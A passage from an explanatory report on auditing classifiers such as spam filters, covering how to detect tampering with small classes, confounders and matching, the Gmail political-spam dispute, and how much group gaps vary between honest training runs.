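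The variance of recall across classes is a poor screen for tampering with a single class, even when the auditor estimates it well. If 100 classes all had 90% recall and someone cut one of them to 78%, the true variance would be about 0.00014, while sampling noise with 50 examples per class would have a variance of 0.0018. The auditor has to look at individual classes instead, and can retest the worst one on fresh data.

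### Pooling and shrinkage

The simplest remedy for small classes is to merge them. With ten classes of 20 examples each merged into one class of 200, an auditor can detect a ten-point fall in recall across all of them. But merging dilutes damage to a single class. If recall falls from 90% to 10% in one of the ten, pooled recall falls by only 8 points, which is too little to detect with 200 examples, although the auditor could easily have seen the drop in that class's own 20 examples.

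Hierarchical Bayesian estimates are a compromise between merging the classes and treating them separately. The auditor assumes that the classes' true recalls come from a common distribution, uses all the data to estimate its centre and spread, and then pulls each class towards the centre. In a simple version, called empirical Bayes, the estimate for a class is

average + *w* × (measured recall − average), where *w* = τ² / (τ² + σ²/*n*)

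τ is the spread of true recall between classes, and σ²/*n* is the squared standard error for a class with *n* examples. Suppose the average is 90%, τ is 5 points and a class has a measured recall of 75%. With 20 examples, *w* is about 0.36 and the estimate is 85%. With 200 examples, *w* is about 0.85 and the estimate is 77%.

Shrinkage deliberately introduces bias to reduce random error. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) tested it by treating 73,988 hospital admissions as the full population and repeatedly drawing evaluation sets of 5,000. Empirical Bayes and an older shrinkage method, the James-Stein estimator, both came much closer to the full-population values than the raw figures did, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. However, Herlihy and colleagues knew of no standard way to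 put confidence intervals around either estimate.

### Can shrinkage hide tampering?

Shrinkage works well when an extreme result in a small class is probably due to chance. Tampering breaks that assumption because the attacker has chosen one class and made it unlike the others.

In a hypothetical example, a filter has 19 large classes with 500 examples each and one small class with 20. The large classes' true recalls average 90%, with a spread of 3 points. Someone tampers with the small class, and the filter now catches only 2 of its 20 examples, or 10%. With the formulas that Herlihy and colleagues used, empirical Bayes estimates the small class's recall at about 62%. That is still the lowest estimate among the 20 classes, but it understates the damage by more than 50 points.

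The empirical Bayes estimate can hide partial damage completely. If the filter catches 14 of the 20 examples, or 70%, the estimate is about 86%, which looks normal for this filter. A test on the raw counts would do somewhat better. If normal recall is 90%, the chance of catching 14 or fewer is about 0.01. That would be low enough to flag the class if the auditor already suspected it, but not after correcting for 20 classes.

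The James-Stein formula, by contrast, applies the same amount of shrinkage to every class regardless of size. Here the large classes provide strong evidence that recall really varies, so the formula estimates the collapsed class's recall at about 15%. Empirical Bayes also shrinks much less if all 20 classes are small, because the collapsed class then greatly increases the estimated spread. The danger is greatest when a rare class is among many common ones with similar recall, which is also an attractive situation for an attacker.

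An auditor screening for tampering should therefore run the tests on raw counts and keep shrunken estimates for describing ordinary variation. The auditor could also shrink each class's recall estimate towards that class's earlier recall instead of the average of the other classes. This keeps some of the gain in precision, but it won't help if the tampering came before the earlier measurements.

### Groups that intersect

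The number of groups grows quickly when auditors combine attributes. In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) count 2,592 groups from six attributes that might matter in a European audit, including ethnicity, nationality and gender. At 143 true members per group, the audit set would need about 370,000 true members before any correction for multiple tests. Actual audit sets are much smaller. Herlihy and colleagues used samples of 5,000 patients, one of which included 2,689 women. Of these women, 620 were over 80, and only six of the women over 80 were Hispanic. Nearly half of the sample's 32 combinations of sex, age and race had fewer than 25 patients.

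Herlihy and colleagues use regression to model each group's performance as a sum of contributions from its race, age and sex, plus a separate term for that exact combination. They can also add explanatory factors, such as earlier hospital visits. The estimate for older Hispanic women draws on data about other Hispanic patients, other older patients and other women. A penalty pushes each term towards zero unless the data support it, and cross-validation sets the penalty's strength.

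On the hospital data, this method tended to give the most accurate estimates for small groups. Its confidence intervals were also up to 20% narrower than the standard ones and no less reliable. Computing them required a specialised bootstrap, because simple intervals around penalised estimates are too narrow.

The regression's penalty can hide tampering from an audit. Suppose an attacker makes a model fail on green cars but not on other cars or other green objects. Almost all of the damage would appear in the regression term for that exact combination, and with few green cars in the data, the penalty may remove that term. Regression is better suited to finding weaknesses that follow a broad attribute, as ordinary errors often do.

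### Collecting more labels

Collecting more labelled examples solves the problem without assumptions about how classes resemble one another, but labels cost money and the auditor can easily collect a biased sample. An auditor who looks for phishing in the filter's own phishing folder will mostly find messages the filter caught, and so overestimate recall. User reports, a different vendor's filter or a random sample of all mail are better sources, although only the random sample is free of selection bias.

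Synthetic examples are easier to get than real ones. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (2023) proposes generating test data for small groups and tries this on the same census income data that Lum and colleagues used. Requiring at least 100 real examples left many combinations of attributes with no result, while the synthetic data gave estimates closer to the truth. But a generator trained on ordinary examples may fail to reproduce the detail that an attacker chose as a target, so a good score on synthetic phishing is weak evidence that the filter catches a particular real campaign.

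### Rules that leave out small groups

Many audits drop small groups, and New York City's rules for audits of hiring software under Local Law 144 allow this. According to the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an auditor may exclude a category that represents less than 2% of the audit data. The text of the rule, reproduced in the policy archive AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools*, is narrower. It lets the auditor leave the category out of the impact ratio, which compares its selection rate with the highest rate for any category. The published summary must still give the reason for the exclusion and the category's number of applicants and selection or scoring rate, so a reader could calculate the missing ratio.

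A percentage threshold doesn't ensure an adequate sample size. An auditor could exclude a category with 1,900 people (1.9%) from an audit of 100,000 applicants, though that is enough people to detect fairly small gaps, but would have to include a category with ten people (2%) in an audit of 500, where the ratio means very little. DCWP has set no specific requirement for statistical significance. A state audit in December 2025 also found enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

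Some fairness measures have a similar effect without formally excluding anyone. One well-known measure multiplies each group's gap by the group's share of the data. Himmelreich and colleagues point out that, with a tolerance of 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1% of the data has essentially no protection, since the classifier could be wrong about every member and still pass.

This weighting also discourages operators from collecting data. Suppose a classifier is 85% accurate overall but only 15% accurate for one group. If the group makes up 1% of the data, the weighted gap is 0.007 and the classifier passes. Doubling the group's share to 2% raises the weighted gap to 0.014, and the same classifier fails.

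A group has not passed an audit if nobody tested it, or if the test had little chance of finding anything. Herlihy and colleagues found no significant variation in missed cases across their patient groups, but they attributed this to small samples and did not conclude that the groups fared equally. Readers of an audit can tell whether a group passed or the test was too weak only if the auditor reports the number of examples and the minimum detectable gap beside every result.

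How an auditor treats an inconclusive result depends on who bears the burden of proof. Himmelreich and colleagues describe an "optimist", who accepts a classifier unless the data show that some group falls below a minimum standard, and a "pessimist", who rejects it unless the data show that every group meets the standard. Suppose the minimum recall is 85% and the filter catches 15 of 20 phishing messages. Rough one-sided lower and upper limits on recall are 59% and 91%. The optimist accepts the filter because the upper limit is above 85%, while the pessimist rejects it because the lower limit is below 85%.

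The pessimist would also reject a filter that caught 18 of 20 examples, because the lower limit on its recall would be 79%. A filter with 90% recall would need about 97 examples to pass. This gives the operator a reason to collect more data, whereas an operator facing an optimist may prefer to keep the sample small. The pessimist's rule is better for deciding whether to certify a classifier, but it would be a bad basis for an accusation, since every rare class would look manipulated until someone had labeled enough examples.

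### Why rare classes favour the attacker

When a class is rare, an attacker can damage it with little loss of overall accuracy, and an auditor has few examples for testing it. In an audit set of 10,000 messages, a class that makes up 0.2% of mail has 20 examples. Cutting its recall from 90% to 60% would lower overall accuracy by 0.06 points. A screen of 100 classes would usually miss the drop if it had only 20 messages from this class before the change and 20 after it. To get 340 examples of the class from a random sample, an auditor would have to label about 170,000 messages.

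## When does a gap come from the group's inputs and not from the classifier?

With enough examples, an auditor can establish that a gap between two groups is real. The gap may exist because one group's inputs are harder to classify, not because the classifier treats the groups differently. Difficulty is then a confounder, a factor that differs between groups and affects the error rate. Collecting more data of the same kind makes the auditor more certain that the gap exists but doesn't show which explanation is correct.

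### One filter, two banks

Suppose a mail filter screens for phishing aimed at the customers of two banks. Some messages are crude, with spelling mistakes and odd links, and others closely copy a real bank letter. The filter catches 95% of the crude messages and 60% of the careful copies, whichever bank they imitate. An auditor tests the filter on 1,000 phishing messages for each bank.

| Target | Crude messages caught | Careful copies caught | All caught |
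|---|---|---|---|
| North Bank | 760 of 800 (95%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 880 of 1,000 (88%) |
| South Bank | 285 of 300 (95%) | 420 of 700 (60%) | 705 of 1,000 (70.5%) |

The gap in recall is 17.5 points, or nearly ten standard errors, so any reasonable screen would flag it. The flag would be correct, because a larger share of the phishing aimed at South Bank's customers reaches them. But the filter treats both banks' customers identically, and South Bank's recall is lower because the criminals who target it are more skilful.

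A confounder can also hide tampering. Suppose someone alters the filter so that its recall for North Bank drops by 10 points on each kind of phishing message, to 85% for crude messages and 50% for careful copies. North Bank's overall recall falls to 78%, which is still 7.5 points higher than South Bank's, even though the filter now does worse for North Bank on both kinds of message. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

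### Base rates, bad labels and skewed audit sets

A base rate is the share of a group's inputs that belong to a class. It doesn't enter the formulas for recall or the false positive rate, but it does affect other measures. In the earlier example, spam made up 30% of one party's mail and 10% of the other's. If the filter now catches 90% of the spam from each party and wrongly diverts 2% of the wanted mail, then out of every 1,000 messages from the first party, the spam folder receives 270 spam messages and 14 wanted ones. For the second party, it receives 90 and 18. The second party could truthfully complain that one in six of its diverted messages was wanted, compared with about one in twenty for its rival, even though the filter diverts wanted mail from both parties at the same 2% rate.

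Base rates can also change error rates by affecting what a classifier learns. Many filters score the sender's domain as well as the message. If a domain sends a lot of spam, a wanted message from it gets a worse score than the same message from a domain that sends less.

Labelling errors can also create a gap. Suppose the auditor has 1,000 spam and 1,000 wanted messages from each party, and the filter has the same error rates as before. The labellers make no mistakes with the first party's mail but mark 10% of the second party's wanted mail as spam. The auditor then counts 1,100 spam messages from the second party. The filter caught 900 of the real ones and 2 of the 100 mislabelled ones, so its measured recall is 902 of 1,100, or 82%, and the labelling errors alone put it eight points below the first party's 90%.

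Labels can also hide errors if they depend on the classifier's own decisions. People rarely open their spam folders, so an auditor who counts every diverted message as spam unless the recipient rescued it will miss most false positives. The group that lost the most wanted mail will also have the most errors hidden. To check for this, the auditor can draw a random sample of messages from each group and ask recipients whether they wanted each one, without showing them where the filter put it.

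Collecting the groups' inputs from different places is just as risky. North Bank's phishing might come from a security company's archive, while South Bank's comes from customer complaints. Customers complain about the phishing that got past the filter, so measured recall for South Bank would be close to zero however well the filter worked.

### Comparing like with like

If the auditor has measured the confounder, standardisation can remove its effect. The auditor calculates recall separately for each kind of input, then averages the results using the same mix for both groups:

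standardised recall = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*r*ₖ

Here *r* is the group's recall on one kind of input, and *w* is that kind's share of the common mix. If the mix is half crude messages and half careful copies, the original filter has a standardised recall of 77.5% for both banks. The altered filter still has 77.5% for South Bank but 67.5% for North Bank, a 10-point drop that was not visible in the overall figures.

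The choice of mix matters when the damage is uneven across kinds of input. If someone cut North Bank's recall only on careful copies, from 60% to 40%, the standardised gap would be 10 points in an even mix but 4 points in a mix with 20% careful copies. The auditor should therefore choose the mix in advance and also report the results for each kind of input.

In matching, the auditor pairs inputs in one group with similar inputs in the other. In the original example, the auditor can make 300 pairs of crude messages and 200 pairs of careful copies. The filter catches 405 of the 500 paired messages from each group, so the gap disappears. But half of the messages have no partner, so the result doesn't cover them.

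Exact matches are rare when inputs have many features. Auditors can instead estimate a propensity score, the probability that an input belongs to the first group given its features, and pair inputs with similar scores. Two inputs with the same score may still have quite different features. The method aims to balance the groups on average, so the auditor needs to check that each feature is balanced after matching.

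A stratified permutation test keeps all the inputs. The auditor shuffles the bank labels among the 1,100 crude messages and, separately, among the 900 careful copies, so each bank keeps its original mix. With the unaltered filter, the shuffled gaps centre on 17.5 points, and the observed gap looks normal. With the altered filter, the shuffled gaps centre on about 15 points in North Bank's favour. The observed gap of 7.5 points is almost five standard deviations below that, so the filter does worse on North Bank's phishing than the bank's mix would predict.

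### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

These methods adjust only for factors the auditor has measured. Sensitivity analysis estimates how strong an unmeasured factor would have to be to overturn the result.

Suppose an auditor has 500 matched pairs, and the filter missed exactly one of the two messages in 60 of them. In 42 of those 60, it missed the message aimed at South Bank. If the two messages in each pair were equally likely to be the one missed, the probability of 42 or more would be about 0.001. If a hidden factor, such as better-forged logos, raised the odds of the South Bank message being the one missed from even to 1.4 to 1, the probability would be about 0.04. At 1.5 to 1, it would be about 0.07. A fairly weak hidden factor could therefore explain the gap, and the auditor would need evidence about the logos before attributing the gap to the filter.

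### Adjusting away the tampering

Adjustment can also remove the effect an auditor is looking for. Suppose someone gives a filter a rule that penalises links to one donation website. The filter now diverts 40% of wanted mail containing the link and 2% of other wanted mail. The link appears in 90% of one party's wanted mail and 5% of the other's, so the parties' false positive rates are about 36% and 4%.

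An auditor who adjusts for the link will find no gap, because the filter treats two messages the same if both contain the link or both lack it. But the rule caused the entire unadjusted gap, and whoever wrote it may have chosen that link because of who uses it.

An auditor should therefore ask where each feature comes from before adjusting for it. The writing quality of a phishing message is fixed before the filter processes it. A blocklist entry or a reputation score computed by the operator is part of the filtering process, so adjusting for it could conceal the cause of the gap. A link is a harder case because the sender chooses to include it but the filter's rule sets the penalty for it. Reporting the gap with and without the adjustment shows how much of the gap the link accounts for. The auditor can then investigate why the filter penalises the link. There may be a good reason, such as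 a history of unsolicited mail.

### Gmail in the 2020 election

The dispute over Gmail's treatment of political mail involves nearly all of these problems. It began with a North Carolina State University study by Iqbal, Khan and colleagues (2022), *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms*. The researchers opened 102 email accounts, 34 each on Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo, and subscribed them to the mailing lists of both presidential candidates and 234 candidates for Congress. The accounts received 318,108 emails between July and November 2020.

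The researchers left 22 accounts on each service untouched. In those accounts, Gmail marked 67.6% of Republican emails and 8.2% of Democratic emails as spam. Outlook marked 75.4% of Republican emails and 95.8% of Democratic emails as spam. Yahoo's rate was 14.2 percentage points higher for Democratic emails. The paper's summary, and news reports that repeated it, describe the Gmail result as 59.3% more Republican emails, but that figure is a difference in percentage points, and the Republican rate was about eight times the Democratic rate.

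The remaining accounts tested the effect of user behaviour, with four accounts per action on each service. On Gmail, reading every email made little difference, but moving emails between folders changed the rates a great deal.

| What the Gmail user did | Democratic emails marked as spam | Republican emails marked as spam | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.2% | 67.6% | 59.4 points |
| Moved all inbox mail to spam | 54.2% | 83.9% | 29.7 points |
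| Moved all spam to the inbox | 0% | 5.3% | 5.3 points |

Outlook and Yahoo barely responded when users moved mail out of the spam folder. Muhammad Shahzad, one of the researchers, stressed the effect of user preferences in an interview with the Washington Post. Pixel Envy's *U.S. Consulting Firm Targeted Victory Likely Driver of Misguided Spam Filter Bias* quotes the interview, in which the researchers also objected that people were taking their finding out of context.

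The 67.6% figure may not be a false positive rate. The accounts had subscribed to every list, which suggests that all the mail was wanted, but Google defines spam as whatever the user doesn't want, and these accounts had no real users to judge that. The figures are closer to a demographic parity gap, since nobody established which spam labels were wrong.

### What the matching left out

Iqbal and colleagues used propensity scores to try to rule out differences between the emails as the cause of the gap. They matched Republican and Democratic emails on ten features, including length, readability, capital letters, links and images. They then repeated the matching for six topic categories, using the words in each email. Gmail's gap stayed above 40 points in every comparison.

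The gap shrank most for emails about campaign events and about political issues. Gmail had marked almost all Republican emails about Senator Lindsey Graham or the "radical left" as spam, and few Democratic emails covered those subjects, so the matching dropped most of those Republican emails. The gap is smaller partly because the matching removed the emails that Gmail had marked as spam most often.

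A more serious weakness is that the matching left out the reputation of each campaign's own domain, how well the campaign authenticated its mail, and how many other recipients had reported that mail. Iqbal and colleagues considered only one attribute of the sender, the address of the server that sent the email. They decided not to use it because over 80% of each party's mail came through four large marketing companies, which they thought filters were unlikely to penalise.

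A sensitivity analysis shows that a single omitted factor could produce the whole Gmail gap only if it were at least 8.2 times as common in Republican mail as in Democratic mail and multiplied the chance of landing in spam by at least 8.2. Such strong confounders are unusual in medicine, but a bad reputation can send almost all of a sender's mail to spam. For example, Gmail would produce the observed rates if it sent to spam all mail from senders with bad reputations and 3% of other mail, and if those senders accounted for about two thirds of Republican mail and 5% of Democratic mail. Nobody has published the figures that would show whether they did.

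Google raised similar points in its response to a Republican complaint, according to the *Factual and Legal Analysis* (2023) of the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces US campaign finance law. Google objected that the study had not examined authentication, settings that senders control or reports from other users, and that the two parties' emails were not identical. It also criticised the study for using 34 Gmail accounts to represent a service with 1.5 billion users, and for including 27 days after the election.

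The objections about omitted factors are much stronger than the one about the number of accounts. Gmail's results were very similar across the 22 untouched accounts, so thousands more of the same kind would probably have changed little. The number of senders is a better reason to question the sample size, because if Gmail judges mail largely by its source, the study has closer to 236 independent observations than 318,108. Even then, a gap this large would be hard to attribute to chance unless a few campaigns sent most of the mail. The untouched accounts were also unusual, because real users move some messages out of spam and report others.

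The researchers acknowledged several of these limits in the published study. According to the FEC's analysis, they said they could not draw conclusions about how the filters behave in general. They had no control over how much mail campaigns sent, how long the campaigns had been active, or how many outside users had marked a message as spam, and could not determine how much these factors influenced the results. They also said they had "no reason to believe" that the companies had deliberately created the biases, and raised the possibility that the filters had learned them from voters who marked campaign mail as spam.

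If so, the labels could be uneven. A person might report mail from a party they dislike even after signing up for it, and the filter would learn from that report. Organised false reporting would be poisoning by outsiders, although no one in the dispute has shown that it happened.

Sending practices alone also can't easily explain why Gmail and Outlook leaned in opposite directions. The campaigns sent their mailings to accounts on both services during the same months, so the filters must have weighed the mail differently or learned from different users. This is evidence that the classifiers contributed to the gaps, but not that anyone at either company intended them.

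### Dismissals that settled no statistical question

In January 2023, the FEC dismissed a complaint by Republican committees that Gmail's filtering was an illegal corporate contribution to Democrats. Under federal law, a contribution must be given to influence an election, and the FEC has long excluded activity with a genuine commercial purpose, even if a candidate benefits. The FEC believed Google's statement that it applied the filter neutrally and for commercial reasons, so it did not need to decide whether the matching was adequate or whether Gmail's error rates differed between the parties.

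The Republican National Committee (RNC) also sued Google in 2022. A district judge dismissed the case, calling the claim of bad faith "pure speculation", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Google just made it easier for campaigns to send you fundraising emails* (2026). In January 2026, an appeals court, the Ninth Circuit (2026), rejected the RNC's California-law claims on legal grounds. *Ninth Circuit Deletes RNC's Lawsuit Over Gmail's Spam Filter*, on Eric Goldman's blog, explains that the RNC was not a Gmail user and that the court saw email as a poor fit for the law on common carriers, which must serve everyone. Because the case ended before the two sides exchanged evidence, Google never had to produce its filtering records.

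### WinRed links and the SURBL blocklist

In 2025, the argument moved from the parties' emails to the links in them, which led to WinRed for Republicans and ActBlue for Democrats. On June 30, Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm, told Google that Gmail was flagging emails with WinRed links as dangerous. Barrabi (2025) writes in *Google scraps Gmail ‘blacklist’ that labeled GOP fundraiser emails ‘dangerous’* that Google's support team took weeks to confirm that its system classified the links as suspicious. Targeted Victory said that Gmail delivered ActBlue emails without flagging them.

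The firm's video compared a seemingly ideal matched pair, two almost identical emails with different links. Reason's *Donald Trump's Antitrust Enforcers Continue Their Harassment Campaign Against Google* (2025) reports that the emails linked to Google Docs, which in turn linked to WinRed and ActBlue. Only the WinRed version carried a warning, and the video didn't show Gmail sending either email to spam. When Reason repeated the test, first with Google Docs and then with direct links, Gmail flagged none of the emails.

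That failure to reproduce the warning doesn't prove that the original was false. By the time Reason published its results on September 5, SURBL, a Dutch company that lists domains associated with spam and malware, had agreed to take WinRed off its blocklist. Google later confirmed that the warnings had been real in a letter to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), quoted by Le Mahieu in *Google Promises Change After ‘Abuse List’ Labeled GOP Emails ‘Dangerous’*. Google said that SURBL's listing of WinRed, combined with other signals, had triggered the label, and that it had stopped using the list after finding that its own protections worked best.

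Google was replying to the letter in which FTC chairman Ferguson accused Gmail of partisan filtering. He had warned that an investigation could follow, but Axios' *Scoop* (2025) noted that he wasn't announcing one. Ferguson also cited a comment from two Republican committees. According to Reason, the committees wrote that only 30% of one committee's emails reached Gmail users' primary inboxes, but they gave no source for the figure and no Democratic rate for comparison. The missing Democratic rate was important because Ferguson's legal theory concerned "comparable messages or messengers".

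The evidence on sending practices partly supports Google's explanation. Krebs on Security published data from Koli-Lõks, an Estonian email intelligence company, showing that WinRed emails hit its spamtraps nearly four times as often as ActBlue emails in the last week of July 2025. SURBL's chief executive said its own traps showed the same pattern and the senders had probably harvested or bought the addresses. But a fair comparison would divide these counts by the number of emails each side sent. Democratic fundraising has also drawn complaints. Data4Democracy's *Hook and squeeze* describes how its barrage of messages brings in money mostly from elderly donors.

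WinRed disputes that the blocklists were neutral. Its *GOP Unity Forces Google to Back Down* states that outside services labelled Republican content "pro-Trump political warmongering". That description would be strong evidence of political judgement if a listing decision rested on it, but WinRed doesn't identify who wrote it or show the record. The two sides also disagree about what SURBL told WinRed. SURBL's chief executive said he offered likely causes but WinRed showed no interest. According to Barrabi, SURBL's email to WinRed never explained the listing.

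A blocklist entry could create a partisan gap without any partisan rule. WinRed says about 7,000 campaigns share its platform, so unsolicited mail from a few could damage the reputation of a link they all use. A careful campaign would then lose wanted mail because of other campaigns' behaviour. An auditor who adjusted for the SURBL listing might find no remaining gap, but would not have checked whether the listing was justified.

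Google's decision to drop the list doesn't settle that question either. emailexpert's *The Reputation Service That Got Caught in Political Crossfire*, a trade site's defence of SURBL, argues that Google gave up accurate data for political reasons. If that were true, removing the list would itself be a deliberate change meant to help chosen senders.

### Counting lost donations

In July 2026, Lars Powell (University of Alabama) and Cameron Ellis (University of Iowa) published an estimate of what the filtering cost Republicans. According to *Email spam filters cost GOP fundraisers estimated $117M in donations last year* (Barrabi, 2026), they compared first-time donations through WinRed in two periods of 2025 with normal levels. Donations fell by 83% among Outlook users from February to April, and by 75% across Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo from June 30 to September 15. Ellis and Powell put the total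 loss at 142,126 first-time donations, worth $117 million based on FEC records.

The estimate depends heavily on what would have happened without the filtering. It comes to about $820 per missing donation, a lot for a first gift by email, so the total presumably includes money new donors would have given later. The expected number of donations is also hard to establish in the year after a presidential election, when interest in campaigns normally drops.

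Even if the estimate is right, lost donations don't measure filtering errors. First-time donors include people who never signed up for a campaign's emails, and a filter that correctly blocked unsolicited mail would reduce their donations too. The pattern across services also doesn't fit well with a decision made only inside Google. Outlook alone had the first, steeper fall, and the later fall affected three competing companies at once. A shared blocklist or a change in sending practices could explain the later fall, and Google says dozens of providers and security companies use the SURBL blocklist.

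### The best case for each side

The Republicans' best evidence of targeting comes from 2022. The RNC said that for part of each month from February to September, Gmail diverted its emails to spam. According to Courthouse News, the RNC's lawyer argued that this tended to happen at the end of the month, when the RNC raised the most money. The lawyer also argued that no other email provider did the same and that the problem disappeared after the RNC sued. General complaints about badly run mailing lists don't explain that timing. Campaigns do send more mail before month-end fundraising deadlines, and Iqbal and colleagues found that Gmail's spam rates tended to rise in weeks with more mail. But the correlation was only about 0.45, and it applied to both parties.

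Google's best evidence includes a test that the RNC ran itself. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, quotes a court's account of it. The RNC sent two groups of users emails with links to different versions of its donation page. Emails with one link reached inboxes at a normal rate, while Gmail sent almost all emails with the other link to spam. The RNC conceded that this suggested Gmail was not filtering its emails because of their message. An operator that wanted to suppress Republican fundraising would have had little reason to let either set of emails through. Still, the test doesn't show what was wrong with the other link.

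Some Republican strategists also accept that technical differences matter. In Greenwood (2026), *Google to Let Political Campaigns Bypass Gmail's Spam Filters*, the head of a Republican-aligned campaign group says that Democrats' email infrastructure gave them an advantage unrelated to their message or candidates. Buzzetti, however, argues in *Gmail just nuked 142,000 campaign donations. They call it spam* that a few companies hold too much unaccountable power over political communication, even if their filters respond only to sender behaviour. This argument concerns who should control the filters, and it would apply even if the error rates were equal.

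The gap also seems to have persisted after the 2020 study, though its size varies greatly between tests. EmailTooltester, a review site, later found that Gmail sent 10.6% of Republican and 4.7% of Democratic emails to spam. Townhall's *This New Study Indicates That Big Tech Is Suppressing GOP Voter Engagement* (2026), an article on a conservative site, reports a 90-day test by Inbox.GOP in which more than half of Republican emails went to spam. If that test took place after Google dropped the SURBL blocklist, the blocklist can't fully explain the gap. None of these tests measured the share of mail that real recipients wanted but didn't get.

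### What Gmail's new programme could reveal

Gmail's exemption for verified political senders, which began in September 2026, could provide better evidence. Campaign Verify, a nonprofit, checks each committee's identity, and a committee breaks the rules if users mark more than 0.3% of its emails as spam over 14 days. Google tried a similar exemption in 2022 but said the RNC never signed up. In a New York Times report republished in The Philadelphia Inquirer, a Democratic strategist predicted the new exemption would flood users with unwanted mail. A Republican strategist said it might show whether campaigns had been landing in spam because of their politics or because they ran "a subpar email program".

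Because verified mail from both parties should reach the inbox, users can judge messages that the ordinary filter might have hidden. Google has to track complaints to enforce the 0.3% limit, so it could publish the rates by party. If users reported the two parties' mail equally often, it would be less likely that the gap arose because recipients wanted one party's mail less. The comparison would still cover only committees that chose to join, and they may be the ones with the best sending practices. To measure Gmail's past errors, Google would also have to run its ordinary filter on the same messages without acting on the results, and ask recipients which ones they had wanted.

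## How large are the gaps that honest training and use produce?

Comparing matched inputs can show that a classifier treats similar inputs differently, but not that anyone tampered with it. Two models trained honestly on the same data can differ in how well they handle a class. Suppose the operator of the mail filter retrained it just before phishing recall fell from 90% to 78%. The auditor would need to know how much phishing recall normally varies between training runs. A significance test on the messages can't show this, because it only accounts for random variation in which messages the auditor sampled.

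### Retraining with a different seed

Training usually starts from random weights, and it shuffles the examples before each pass through the data. A number called the seed determines these random choices, so changing the seed produces a different model from the same training procedure.

Overall accuracy usually changes little from one random seed to another. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment by Picard, who trained an image classifier with 50 seeds on ImageNet, a benchmark of photos in 1,000 classes, and found that accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1 points. Models that learn from few examples can be much less stable. In *Overcoming Labelled Data Scarcity for Defect Classification in Scanning Tunneling Microscopy* (2025), the standard deviation over 50 seeds reached 11 points for one type of model.

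Accuracy on individual classes can vary much more between training runs than overall accuracy does. In *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained ten copies of a classifier on CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 classes. The standard deviation was 0.25 percentage points for overall accuracy and almost 6 points, or 23 times as large, for the least stable class. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the least stable class had a standard deviation 4 times that of overall accuracy.

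Part of that difference comes from the number of test images. Each CIFAR-100 class has 100, while overall accuracy uses all 10,000. If errors on different images are independent, the standard deviation of a typical class's accuracy will be about 10 times that of overall accuracy, even if the class is no harder to learn than the others. The same reasoning gives a factor of 3.2 for CIFAR-10, which accounts for most of the ratio of 4.

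Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, found that a model's errors on different CIFAR-10 test images are nearly independent. Jordan trained 60,000 models at each of four training lengths. After the longest training, the best and worst models differed by 1.4 points in overall accuracy. But the quarter of models that did best on one half of the test images beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points, so the models were almost equally good. The finding doesn't hold when training is unstable or when the test inputs differ from the training data.

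Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, found large differences of this second kind. They studied a speech recogniser, which transcribes speech instead of classifying it, and adapted it to audiobook recordings with six different seeds. On other audiobook recordings, the six versions' error rates differed by at most 0.04 points. On Common Voice, a more varied collection of speech, they differed by up to 8.57 points. In a third collection, the error rate for Black speakers, the worst-served group, varied by up to 4.68 points, although the usual 95% interval from a single run was 1.76 points wide.

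When Ginjala and colleagues enlarged their accent test set from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings, the spread between seeds barely changed, so the small size of the original set can't explain it. More varied training data reduced the effect of the seed on most measures. The six versions performed similarly on audiobooks, so an operator who tested them only on audiobooks would have missed the differences between them.

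Simple models can vary a lot too. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, repeatedly retrained models that predict outcomes such as employment, changing the seed and the data split. Across thousands of models, the demographic parity gap often spanned about 20 points, while accuracy usually spanned less than five. Hays and colleagues used datasets of only 3,000 records and expect less variation with larger ones.

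In some systems, the gap doesn't vary between runs. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) reports 20 runs of a pipeline that corrects a model's outputs for bias after training. In every run, the false positive rate was 77.3% for international people and 43.8% for domestic people. An auditor therefore has to measure normal variation in the system being audited rather than use a figure from another system.

### Data order and outright failures

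Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, asked which random choice in training most affects the gap between groups. They trained small networks to predict income, 50 times per condition. The gap in error rates between men and women varied widely when they changed only the order of the data, but hardly varied when they changed only the initial weights. The examples a model sees last have the most influence on its gap.

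Ganesh and colleagues also widened the gap on purpose by arranging the order of the examples in one final training pass, with little effect on overall performance. Inspecting the dataset afterwards would not reveal this, because the records were the same.

Honest training occasionally produces a model that fails on nearly all of one class. In *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems*, Pham, Qian and colleagues (2020) trained a small digit-recognition network 16 times with the same settings, and one of the models failed almost completely on a single digit. Such a failure would be easy to spot because each digit makes up about a tenth of the data.

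They also fixed the seed and still got different models, because software running in parallel can add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. In 16 such runs of a larger network, recall for "camel" ranged from 38.1% to 90.5%. There were only 21 camel images, of which the worst model recognised 8 and the best 19.

### Compression and data augmentation

Operators often compress a model before deploying it. Pruning removes some of the weights, and quantisation stores them with less precision. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 ImageNet models at each level of pruning. They counted the classes whose recall changed significantly compared with unpruned models, after allowing for the change in overall accuracy.

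| Weights removed | Overall accuracy | Classes with a significant change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | – |
| 30% | 76.5% | 68 |
| 50% | 75.9% | 170 |
| 70% | 75.0% | 372 |
| 90% | 72.6% | 637 |

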